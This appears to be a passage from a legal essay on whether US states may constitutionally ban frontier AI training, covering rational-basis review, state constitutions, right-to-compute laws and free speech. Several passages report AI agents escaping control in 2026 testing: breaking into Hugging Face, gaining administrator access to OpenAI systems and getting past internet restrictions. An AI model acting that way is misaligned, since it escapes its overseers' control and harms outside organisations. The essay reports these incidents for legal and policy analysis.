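A training ban is hardest to justify by the harms a model causes after release, because states already pursue those harms under general law. By November 2026, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press, alleging harms that included dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and asks a court to end what the complaint calls a "dangerous public nuisance". These suits concern the product's use in the state, regardless of where OpenAI trained it. A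 rule on sale or use could also apply wherever the model was trained, while a local training ban would leave Floridians free to use a model trained in Texas.

A legislature that wants a ban therefore has to predict that some future model will be too dangerous to test, store or release under any rules that people can reliably follow. The July break-in partly supports that prediction, because a leading company lost control of hundreds of agents and, by its own account, learned of the attack from the victim. But most of the failures had known fixes. The prediction is more convincing for a model that could defeat well-run security than for one that escaped from a badly monitored test.

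### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about both. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used an environment with known weaknesses to test models it knew were dangerous.

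The state makes two legal claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading and that its agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court required the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. The state tries to meet that test by arguing that unsafe testing's potential harm outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

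The allegations of harm inside California are fairly general. The complaint's introduction mentions attacks on databases of widely used code, on informational websites and on foreign government databases that hold health information. It also says that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, but the state cannot easily present OpenAI as a victim when the company's own conduct is at issue. For everyone else, the complaint describes a danger to any computer connected to the internet. NPR reports that the feared targets include power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions, but the state does not claim that an OpenAI agent has shut down a California hospital.

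The complaint also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments. This argument is useful because the expense occurs now and in California, even if no agent ever attacks. If 400 hospitals each spent $250,000 on extra security, they would have $100 million less to spend on patients. The state would still have to show that AI tests caused the spending, since hospitals already have to defend themselves against human criminals.

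OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but the state says it cannot tell because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that the agents took about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face. If the court counted each of those actions the same way, the total would be $88 million.

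OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and he pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The argument about being singled out may help OpenAI in court, where the state has to prove that this company behaved unreasonably, but in a legislature it would support a law that covers every lab.

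No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and the suit does not seek to end frontier training. The complaint says that AI has great potential to produce scientific breakthroughs and guard against cyberattacks if companies develop it safely. A developer challenging a later training ban would quote that passage. The state could reply that the model statute is consistent with the passage, since the ban ends when an agency finds that companies can train these models safely.

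Other states share some of California's concerns. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded information from OpenAI and warned of serious risks to the public. But his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI released an experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI describes the main model as internal-only. A legislature should not repeat that mistake in its findings, because the difference between testing and release is central to the case for acting before a product reaches the market.

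### How large the danger is

Nobody has traced a mass-casualty event to the training of an AI model. The incidents of 2026 fell far short of the catastrophe that the model statute is meant to prevent, and no publicly known break-in by an escaped agent has come close to the harm that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

Developers also tend to rate the danger from their own models' misalignment as low. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, estimated a very low but not negligible risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company knows its models better than any outsider, but it also profits from selling them, and it wrote the report before it disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations. Those breaches do not disprove the rating, because a model can break into a computer during a badly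 arranged test without being likely to cause a disaster.

Some people inside the industry are much more worried. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

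The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar spread of opinion. Some experts consider a lasting loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. When it came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, the report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause such a loss but were improving in relevant ways. The attack showed that agents could coordinate and get past a major developer's controls, but OpenAI contained them once it knew what was happening, so this was not the permanent loss of control that the report describes.

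Researchers disagree about how severe the harm from AI could be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet about two-thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The answers date from 2023, before most of the progress that now worries legislators, and expertise in building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. The survey still supports a legislature's claim that fear of catastrophe is not confined to a fringe, as well as its opponents' claim that researchers have not reached a consensus.

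The *International AI Safety Report* calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government may adopt useless or harmful measures if it acts early, but may act too late if it waits for proof. The amount of evidence the Constitution requires is a separate question from the amount a careful legislator would want.

That legislator would also have to consider the benefits the state would lose. Besides slowing medical research, the ban could deprive hospitals of models that find flaws in their software before criminals do. If it slowed defenders without slowing attackers, it might leave residents less safe. OpenAI has argued that society becomes more resilient when many people have access to AI. It compares this to seat belts and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison works for harms that society can survive and learn from, such as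 car crashes and most cyberattacks, but it provides little reassurance about a disaster that society could not recover from.

The economic cost of a ban would be large in California. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that found the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, which the state can spend on anything, including hospitals and fire services.

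If a two-year ban delayed treatments that would have saved 500 residents a year, it would cause 1,000 deaths. If it also removed some chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million residents, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused once that chance exceeded 0.1 percent. A legislator who put the chance at 1 percent would favour the ban, and one who put it at 0.01 percent would oppose it. Neither could take the number from the survey, which covered the long-run effects of AI rather than two years of training in one state. The calculation also assumes that the ban would stop the dangerous model from being built anywhere, which a single state could not guarantee.

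## Rational-basis review of a training ban

A court reviewing a training ban would not ask the state to do this calculation. Under *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court's most lenient statement of rational-basis review, courts must uphold an economic or social law if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could provide a rational basis for it.

The challenger bears the entire burden and must rule out every reason that might support the law, including reasons no legislator gave. The state does not have to produce evidence. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Beach* that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". If a state offered five reasons for banning frontier training and a developer refuted four of them, the fifth would be enough to uphold the ban.

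Courts apply heightened scrutiny instead when a law burdens a fundamental right or classifies people by a trait such as race or sex. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that restrictions on AI may raise First Amendment questions but do not affect any fundamental right not listed in the Constitution. The Supreme Court has usually looked for such unlisted rights in the nation's history and traditions, and Mark and Scher find no right to technological innovation there. They discuss licences for AI models and secrecy for AI research, but the same reasoning applies to a training ban.

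### How the test became so lenient

The Supreme Court turned away from *Lochner* in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish*. The next year, in *United States v. Carolene Products*, it upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk" between states. Filled milk is skimmed milk with a cheap fat such as coconut oil in place of the cream. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote in the opinion that courts should presume the existence of facts that support an ordinary commercial law.

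Under Stone's opinion, if a law depends on a particular state of facts, a challenger may show that those facts no longer exist. Stone also suggested, in a famous footnote, that courts might look harder at laws that infringe a specific constitutional right, interfere with the political process or target minorities who cannot protect themselves through that process.

In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from replacing a broken lens without a prescription, even if they could measure the pieces and grind an identical one. The law exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. Justice William Douglas admitted that the law might be "needless" and "wasteful" in many cases. But he reasoned that the legislature might have thought people needed prescriptions often enough to justify the rule, and that it could deal with a problem one step at a time.

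The U.S. Supreme Court's *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co.* (1981) shows how much contrary evidence a law can withstand. Minnesota had banned shops from selling milk in plastic containers that customers could not return or refill, but it allowed throwaway paperboard cartons. The law's stated purposes were to conserve resources and energy and reduce waste. Opponents won in the state courts after a trial on whether it would achieve any of these purposes. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the Minnesota Supreme Court's ruling, *Clover Leaf Creamery Co. v. State* (1979), the evidence showed that plastic was easier to recycle and burn than paper, and better for landfills.

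The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the ban was constitutional if legislators could rationally have decided that it might encourage greener packaging, whether or not it would.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Beach*, upholding a rule for which hardly anyone had offered a reason. Some companies receive television signals through a dish on a roof and send them by wire to the flats below. Under federal law, such a company did not need a local franchise if the buildings it served had a common owner and its wires did not use a public right of way, but a company that linked separately owned buildings did. The Federal Communications Commission, which had to apply the rule, told the appeals court that it knew of no good policy behind the distinction beyond what one of the judges had suggested. By the Supreme Court's account, the appeals court called that suggestion "a naked intuition,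 unsupported by conceivable facts or policies". The justices supplied reasons of their own. For example, Congress might have assumed that systems serving commonly owned buildings were usually too small to be worth regulating.

### Due process and equal protection

A developer would probably challenge the ban on two grounds. Under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, it would argue that the ban as a whole is not rationally related to any legitimate state interest. Under the Equal Protection Clause, it would accept for the sake of argument that the state may restrict training, but challenge where the state drew the line. The model statute makes a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations a crime but allows one of 9 × 10²⁵, so the state would need a conceivable reason for treating the two companies differently. Courts apply almost the same lenient test to both claims, so a developer that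 lost one would usually lose the other.

A third claim could arise from how officials enforce the ban. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one", a single person whom officials had intentionally and irrationally treated worse than others in the same position. If a state attorney general prosecuted one AI company and ignored a rival's identical training run, the first company might try this argument. Mark and Scher think it would rarely succeed against AI regulators, but they advise officials to record the evidence for treating one developer more harshly than another.

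### The model statute in court

Courts can dismiss a rational-basis challenge before anyone presents evidence, because a state may rely on speculation to justify a law. A developer that challenges the model statute might therefore never get to present its expert witnesses.

The developer would presumably first argue that the danger is speculative, since no AI training run has ever caused mass casualties. That objection is weak because under *Beach* a legislature may act on rational speculation, and under *Jacobson* it may choose between rival scientific opinions. But the Supreme Court said in *Heller v. Doe* (1993) that even under this test, a law must have "some footing in the realities" of its subject. The break-in at Hugging Face and the agent that got past its internet restrictions during training would give the state that footing.

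The developer could next argue that the threshold is arbitrary, because a model does not suddenly become dangerous when its training passes 10²⁶ operations. But any numerical cutoff treats some nearly identical cases differently, and courts accept this under rational-basis review. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made state police officers retire at 50, even though Robert Murgia had passed a rigorous medical examination four months before his 50th birthday. California had also already chosen 10²⁶ for SB 53. A much lower threshold, such as 10¹⁵ operations, could fail. A single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second reaches that total in two and a half seconds, and the state would struggle to name any conceivable danger in so little training.

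A more technical objection is that the ban misses some dangerous models. A developer with efficient methods might use only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that excels at breaking into computers. Under *Lee Optical*, however, a legislature may start with the part of a problem that seems most serious to it, so the ban doesn't have to cover every dangerous model. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Kasler v. Lockyer* (2000) when it upheld a ban on listed assault weapons, rejecting the complaint that the list left out guns that worked in much the same way.

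The argument that training will simply move to another state is stronger as policy than as law. Minnesota did not have to show that its ban on plastic milk jugs would reduce waste, nor would a state have to show that its training ban would reduce the number of dangerous models worldwide. It would probably be enough to suggest that moving a training run takes time, that fewer incompletely tested agents would run on local networks, or that other states might follow its example. These reasons are weaker than Minnesota's, however, because a model trained elsewhere can cause the same harm to the state's residents, while a jug discarded in Minnesota stays there.

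The developer's economists would testify about lost medical research, jobs and tax revenue. Under *Lee Optical*, weighing a law's advantages against its disadvantages is the legislature's job. Even proof that the ban would cause more deaths than it was likely to prevent would not show that legislators were irrational to believe otherwise.

The developer might finally argue that a milder rule would work, as OpenAI's account of the July break-in suggests. But rational-basis review does not require a state to choose the least restrictive measure. Minnesota could have charged a deposit on plastic jugs instead of banning them, and that did not make its ban irrational. The same objection could defeat the training ban under strict scrutiny, which is one reason developers would want a court to treat training as speech.

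The model statute would very probably pass easily. The ruling would establish only that the state may enact the ban, because the judge would not decide whether it is a good idea. In *Lee Optical*, Justice Douglas upheld Oklahoma's rule on lenses while suspecting that it wasted people's money. A court victory would therefore not prove that the training ban was justified, just as *Lee Optical* did not prove that the lens rule improved anyone's eyesight.

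Even if a court upheld the ban in 2027, a developer could challenge it again in 2040 under *Carolene Products* by trying to show that the facts had changed, for example because reliable safety methods had become standard. The model statute gives developers an easier route, since they can ask the agency to find that training has become safe and go to court if the agency unreasonably refuses.

### Laws that fail the test

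In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Supreme Court "hardly ever" strikes down a policy under rational-basis review. The main exceptions involve hostility to a group of people.

Congress changed the food stamp programme in 1971 to exclude most households that included unrelated people. The legislative record suggested the purpose was to keep "hippies" from receiving benefits. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the Court held that a bare desire to harm a politically unpopular group is not a legitimate interest. The government also argued that the rule prevented fraud, but other provisions already dealt with fraud, and people who wanted to cheat could easily rearrange their households to qualify.

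In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, though not for nursing homes or fraternity houses, and then refused to grant it. The city cited the neighbours' fears, the risk of flooding and the number of residents. The Court held that the neighbours' unsupported fears were not a legitimate ground for refusal, and that the other concerns would apply equally to a nursing home on the same site.

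AI companies are unpopular, and legislators debating a training ban would criticize them harshly. A developer's lawyers would cite these remarks and compare public fear of AI to the neighbours' fears in *Cleburne*, but the comparison is weak. The excluded households in *Moreno* were poor and the residents in *Cleburne* had faced a long history of prejudice, while the largest developers can hire lobbyists in every state capital. More importantly, the Court rejected the other reasons for those rules because they made little sense given what the government already did, whereas a legislature can rationally believe that a larger training run is more dangerous than a smaller one.

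Economic favouritism is a more realistic problem for a state. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state may pass a law solely to protect one business from another, and most of the cases have been about casket sales. Tennessee allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, and getting a licence took two years and included training in embalming. Nathaniel Craigmiles, a pastor, sold caskets in Chattanooga for much less than funeral homes charged. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the Sixth Circuit struck down the requirement because it did nothing for health or consumers, and protecting an interest group from competition is not a legitimate purpose. The Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), in which Louisiana had tried to stop Benedictine monks from selling plain wooden caskets made at their monastery, although the state did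 not require a casket for burial.

The Tenth Circuit upheld a nearly identical Oklahoma law in *Powers v. Harris* (2004). The court reasoned that states routinely give special benefits to local industries, and that protecting one from competition within the state is a legitimate interest unless the law violates some other constitutional or federal rule.

The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, agreed with the coffin sellers in *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008) that economic protectionism alone cannot justify a law. Alan Merrifield kept animals out of buildings without using pesticides. California exempted workers like him from its licensing exam if they dealt with bats, raccoons or squirrels, but not if they dealt with mice, rats or pigeons. The state defended the exam as a way to teach people about pesticides, but the exempt workers were more likely than Merrifield to encounter them,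 so the exemption contradicted the state's reason for the exam. The court struck down the distinction as economic protectionism.

The exemptions in the model statute have obvious explanations other than favouritism, such as the limits on a state's power over federal operations.

If legislators exempted companies headquartered in the state, the state would have trouble justifying the exemption as a safety measure, because the danger from a training run does not depend on where the company is based. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985), the Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that Alabama could not tax out-of-state insurers more heavily just to help local ones compete. The exemption would also invite a claim under the dormant Commerce Clause, under which courts review laws that favour local business much more strictly. A court might strike down only the exemption, leaving local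 companies subject to the ban.

An exemption for companies that have already trained a covered model would be a less obvious way to protect established businesses. States may sometimes do this. In *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the Supreme Court let the city ban pushcarts from the French Quarter but exempt vendors who had worked there for at least eight years. Only two vendors qualified, so the ban still removed most of the carts. An exemption for established AI developers would cover nearly every company capable of a covered run, and those companies would train the most powerful models. The law would do little except keep out new competitors. A start-up that challenged it in the Fifth, Sixth or Ninth Circuit would have a serious chance of winning.

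### States that ask for more

A state's highest court has final authority over the meaning of the state's constitution, and some of these courts require a stronger justification for a law than the federal rational-basis test does. A developer could therefore sue in state court under the state constitution alone. If the developer won, the US Supreme Court could not reverse the decision the way it reversed the Minnesota Supreme Court's decision on milk containers.

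Texas, which has many data centres, is the most important example. In *Patel v. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court struck down, by 6 votes to 3, a requirement that eyebrow threaders, who remove hair with a loop of cotton thread, complete 750 hours of beautician training. The state conceded that as many as 320 of those hours had nothing to do with threading. Under the court's test, an economic law fails if its purpose has no arguable rational relation to a legitimate interest. It also fails if its actual effect on the challenger has no such relation, or is so burdensome that it is oppressive in light of that interest.

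The developer's expert witnesses would matter much more under this test. They could testify that the company had moved its training run to Oklahoma within weeks and that Texans were using the resulting model, so the ban had almost no effect on safety. Texas could answer that a burden is oppressive only in proportion to the harm the state is trying to prevent, and that a requirement of 320 useless hours of beauty school is hard to compare with a ban meant to prevent thousands of deaths. The court could still ask whether the ban did anything to prevent those deaths.

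The Texas Supreme Court later limited *Patel* in *Texas Department of State Health Services v. Crown Distributing* (2022), a case that resembles a training ban more closely. Companies challenged a state ban on making hemp products for smoking. The court upheld the ban because the state constitution does not protect every way of earning a living, and because Texas had long prohibited and regulated products made from the cannabis plant. A state lawyer defending a training ban would cite the case because the court let Texas forbid production altogether, but a developer would respond that the court relied partly on the history of cannabis regulation and that no state has a history of prohibiting computation.

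Courts in several other states have also moved away from the federal approach:

- Pennsylvania requires a "real and substantial relation" between an economic law and its purpose, and forbids laws that are unduly oppressive. In *Ladd v. Real Estate Commission* (2020), its highest court used this standard to revive a challenge by a woman who managed holiday rentals online and did not want to spend three years as a broker's apprentice.
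- Georgia's highest court struck down a licensing requirement for lactation consultants in *Raffensperger v. Jackson* (2023), because the state had not shown that unlicensed ones harmed anybody.
- Minnesota's highest court rejected a numerical threshold in *State v. Russell* (1991). A statute punished possession of three grams of crack cocaine as severely as ten grams of powder, and the court found too little evidence for the difference. It was particularly concerned that nearly everyone charged with possessing crack was Black.

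These decisions would give a developer useful language, but almost all of them concern licences for fairly harmless work, and none concerns a law meant to prevent mass casualties. A judge who demands evidence that a lactation consultant is dangerous may be more cautious about overruling a legislature on an AI system that could attack hospitals. *Russell* is the most worrying for a state, because a court that will not accept thresholds of ten grams and three grams on a prosecutor's word might also ask the state to justify a threshold of 10²⁶.

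### The right to compute

Montana's *Right to Compute Act*, signed in April 2025, raised the standard by statute. Under the act, government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines such an interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means.

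This is close to strict scrutiny, and it rules out most of the arguments a state could make under *Beach*. Montana could not rely on speculation, because the restriction has to be *demonstrably* necessary, and it could not ignore milder rules, because the definition of a compelling interest requires that none would suffice. Preventing mass casualties would surely count as an interest of the highest order, and the act's preamble mentions industry leaders' concern that some powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. But a developer could argue that better monitoring would have prevented the 2026 break-ins, and the model statute would probably fail on the evidence available at the end of that year.

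Montana could argue from the wording that the act doesn't cover a training ban. The act protects computing for "lawful purposes", and a ban would make frontier training unlawful, but that reading would exempt every ban from the act. A better argument is that the act describes the restrictions it covers as infringing citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression. If a court treated that description as a condition, a developer would first have to show that the ban infringed one of those rights.

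The act also requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says the Montana law also requires a shutdown mechanism, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Montana's right-to-compute law appears to be the only broad one that any state had enacted by late 2026. Arizona's law, enacted in the same month, only stops local governments from restricting computing at a residence, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). It would not affect a state training ban or protect a commercial data centre.

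Attempts elsewhere have mostly stalled. New Hampshire's House passed a bill with Montana's standard in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026), and it did not become law. Idaho legislators considered a measure that the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) describes as prohibiting targeted AI regulation. It failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, and South Carolina's had gone to committee in January. More bills are likely, because the American Legislative Exchange Council, an organisation of mostly conservative legislators and businesses, offers a model bill with the same strict standard, the *Right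 to Compute Act*.

A ban on frontier training by a Montana city or state agency would conflict with the Right to Compute Act. The act also covers state laws, but one legislature cannot bind the next. If a majority in each house passed the model statute in 2027 and the governor signed it, the newer and more specific law would normally prevail. Careful legislators would say so in the text or repeal the conflicting part of the act in the same bill.

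A constitutional right to compute would outrank any state statute, so legislators could not override it by passing a training ban. Amending Montana's constitution through the legislature takes the votes of two-thirds of all legislators and then a majority of voters. New Hampshire requires three-fifths of each house and then two-thirds of voters. Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained* reports that New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional right to compute in 2025 and that the House killed it. Had it been adopted, opponents of frontier training would have needed those same majorities to repeal it.

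Montana's legislators tried to get some of this protection without a constitutional amendment. The act includes a finding that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression already contain a fundamental right to use computational resources. If the Montana Supreme Court agreed, repealing the statute would not remove the right. But courts decide what the constitution means, and they may consider the legislature's finding without being bound by it.

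### Whether the test is too lenient for AI

Supporters of these laws think rational-basis review lets states restrict AI without good reasons. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* compares it to an appeal in an office. A manager makes everyone write to customers by hand, and an employee shows the manager's superior evidence that the policy loses sales. The superior finds the evidence convincing but keeps the policy because she can imagine advantages the manager never mentioned, such as less stress from email. *Beach* allows a judge to do roughly this. Appleseed AI adds that the test discourages legislatures from working carefully, since a detailed explanation gives a court more to examine. It also argues that AI models are tools for speech and business too important for such casual review.

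It predicts that states other than Montana will usually win when companies challenge their AI laws. For a training ban, this prediction probably holds for the federal claim but overstates the chances of states such as Texas and Pennsylvania.

Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, object to compute thresholds in particular. They want states to punish harmful conduct instead of regulating computing power, and they imagine a family learning that its home server is too powerful to run without permission. A home server with one chip of the kind described above would need about 7,900 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the model statute would not affect the family. Barkley and Chinault accept that California's SB 1047 aimed its thresholds at the largest developers, but they fear that a first threshold makes a lower one easier to pass.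 This concern has some force against the model statute, which lets an agency change the threshold by rule. Under *Lee Optical*, a court would do little to stop the agency from lowering the threshold unless the new number was absurd.

ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* also points out that the bill would still have allowed narrower rules against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. These are all harms that people already suffer. A legislature worried about an unprecedented catastrophe would find it much harder to show that a restriction was demonstrably necessary, because the clearest evidence would be the catastrophe itself. A standard that demands strong evidence before the state may act therefore determines who bears the risk while the evidence is missing, as New York's treatment of fracking did.

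The usual defence of the lenient test is that people who dislike an economic law can try to change it at the next election. Justice Stone's footnote in *Carolene Products* makes an exception for minorities who cannot protect themselves that way, but companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars do not need it. The defence is weaker for people outside the state, who might lose a medical discovery because of a ban they had no vote on. It is also weaker for future patients, although the same is true of future victims of a dangerous model. Judges have no special skill in comparing the interests of those patients and victims, and the comparison would still involve guesswork under a stricter test.

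## Free speech, research and vague definitions

A developer that expected to lose under rational-basis review would ask for a stricter test, and free speech is its best argument for one. If a judge treated frontier training as expression protected by the First Amendment, the state would have to defend its ban with evidence rather than speculation. The developer's expert testimony on milder rules and relocation, which a rational-basis court could ignore, might then decide the case.

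What the state must show depends on whether its law targets speech because of its content. If the law burdens speech without regard to content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. If the law targets content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of achieving it. Courts often uphold laws under intermediate scrutiny but rarely under strict scrutiny.

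### Code, information and editing

The developer would start with the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program. The federal government classed such software as a munition and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2 to 1 that his source code, the version programmers write and read, was expression. It held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, and the court held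 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is broader. To hinder drug companies' marketing, Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. The Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech". A developer would argue that a model's weights are information distilled from a very large collection of documents, so a state that forbids producing weights forbids the creation of information.

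In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts as expression, much like an editor's choice of articles. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis. Musk's xAI relied on *Moody* when it sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) claims that AI companies "engage in speech when designing, training, and fine-tuning a model". Engineers choose which texts to include, write ideal answers to contested questions, and draft the rubrics that graders use to reward one answer over another. In the complaint's example, a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets trains a model on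 selected data until it names Gilgeous-Alexander rather than Jokić as the best basketball player.

No judge has ruled on this argument. The court paused the case in April at the parties' request, and the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no decision on the speech claim by mid-November. A ruling would also be hard to apply to a training ban, because xAI objects that Colorado wants to change what its model, Grok, tells people, while the model statute treats AI models alike regardless of their political slant or purpose.

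### Arithmetic as conduct

Courts that protect code as speech still let governments regulate what the code does. Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because federal law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not the ideas it expressed.

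Mark and Scher apply a similar distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss as text, but not weights, which give instructions to a machine and which people cannot read. They compare an AI system to a skyscraper. Architects use the plans to communicate ideas to engineers and masons, but a city can regulate the building's elevator shafts and fire exits. Mark and Scher concede that expression and function are harder to separate in a language model, because its function is to produce language.

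The model statute avoids much of this difficulty because it restricts neither the algorithm nor its publication. An engineer could write training code in the state, teach it to students and post it online. The only crime would be running it past the threshold on chips in the state. A developer that wants to train a model is therefore in a different position from Bernstein and Junger, who wanted to publish code.

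A state's lawyers would also cite *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). Ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a supplier to stop it from selling to non-union peddlers, which would have broken Missouri's law against restraint of trade. The Supreme Court unanimously let the state stop the picketing because a state may outlaw a course of conduct even when people carry it out partly through words. By that reasoning, a training run is not immune from a ban just because people use code and instructions to start it.

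The developer's best reply is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only the largest newspapers paid. The Supreme Court struck the tax down, even though ink is not speech. A developer could argue that a language model needs computation as a newspaper needs ink, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations likewise burdens only the largest producers. The comparison is good, but Minnesota's main reason for the tax was revenue, which it could have raised from businesses generally. The model statute's threshold has a safety purpose, and the law also covers models that produce no language.

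If the state won this argument outright, the First Amendment would not apply to its ban, as in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials had closed an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment was not involved because prostitution expresses nothing, and it distinguished *Minneapolis Star* as a case about singling out people who engage in expression. The lenient test therefore applies if training is like the prostitution in *Arcara*, but the state must justify the ban if training is like the ink in *Minneapolis Star*.

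xAI's own description of training helps the state more than the company probably intended. The editorial work in the complaint consists of choosing documents, writing answers and ranking responses, and people do all of that. But most of the operations go into pretraining, in which software adjusts the weights automatically. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in her *Moody* concurrence, asking whether a platform that left an AI tool to decide what was hateful would still be making an expressive choice of its own. And the developer in Oklahoma City could change his model's opinion of Jokić with far fewer than the 10²⁴ additional operations a year that the model statute permits. A court would more likely than not treat the ban as a rule about conduct, but the law is too unsettled for a state to rely on it.

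### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

The first prominent ruling on AI and free speech concerned a chatbot's outputs. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with chatbots based on celebrities and fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss them on 21 May 2025 (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were.

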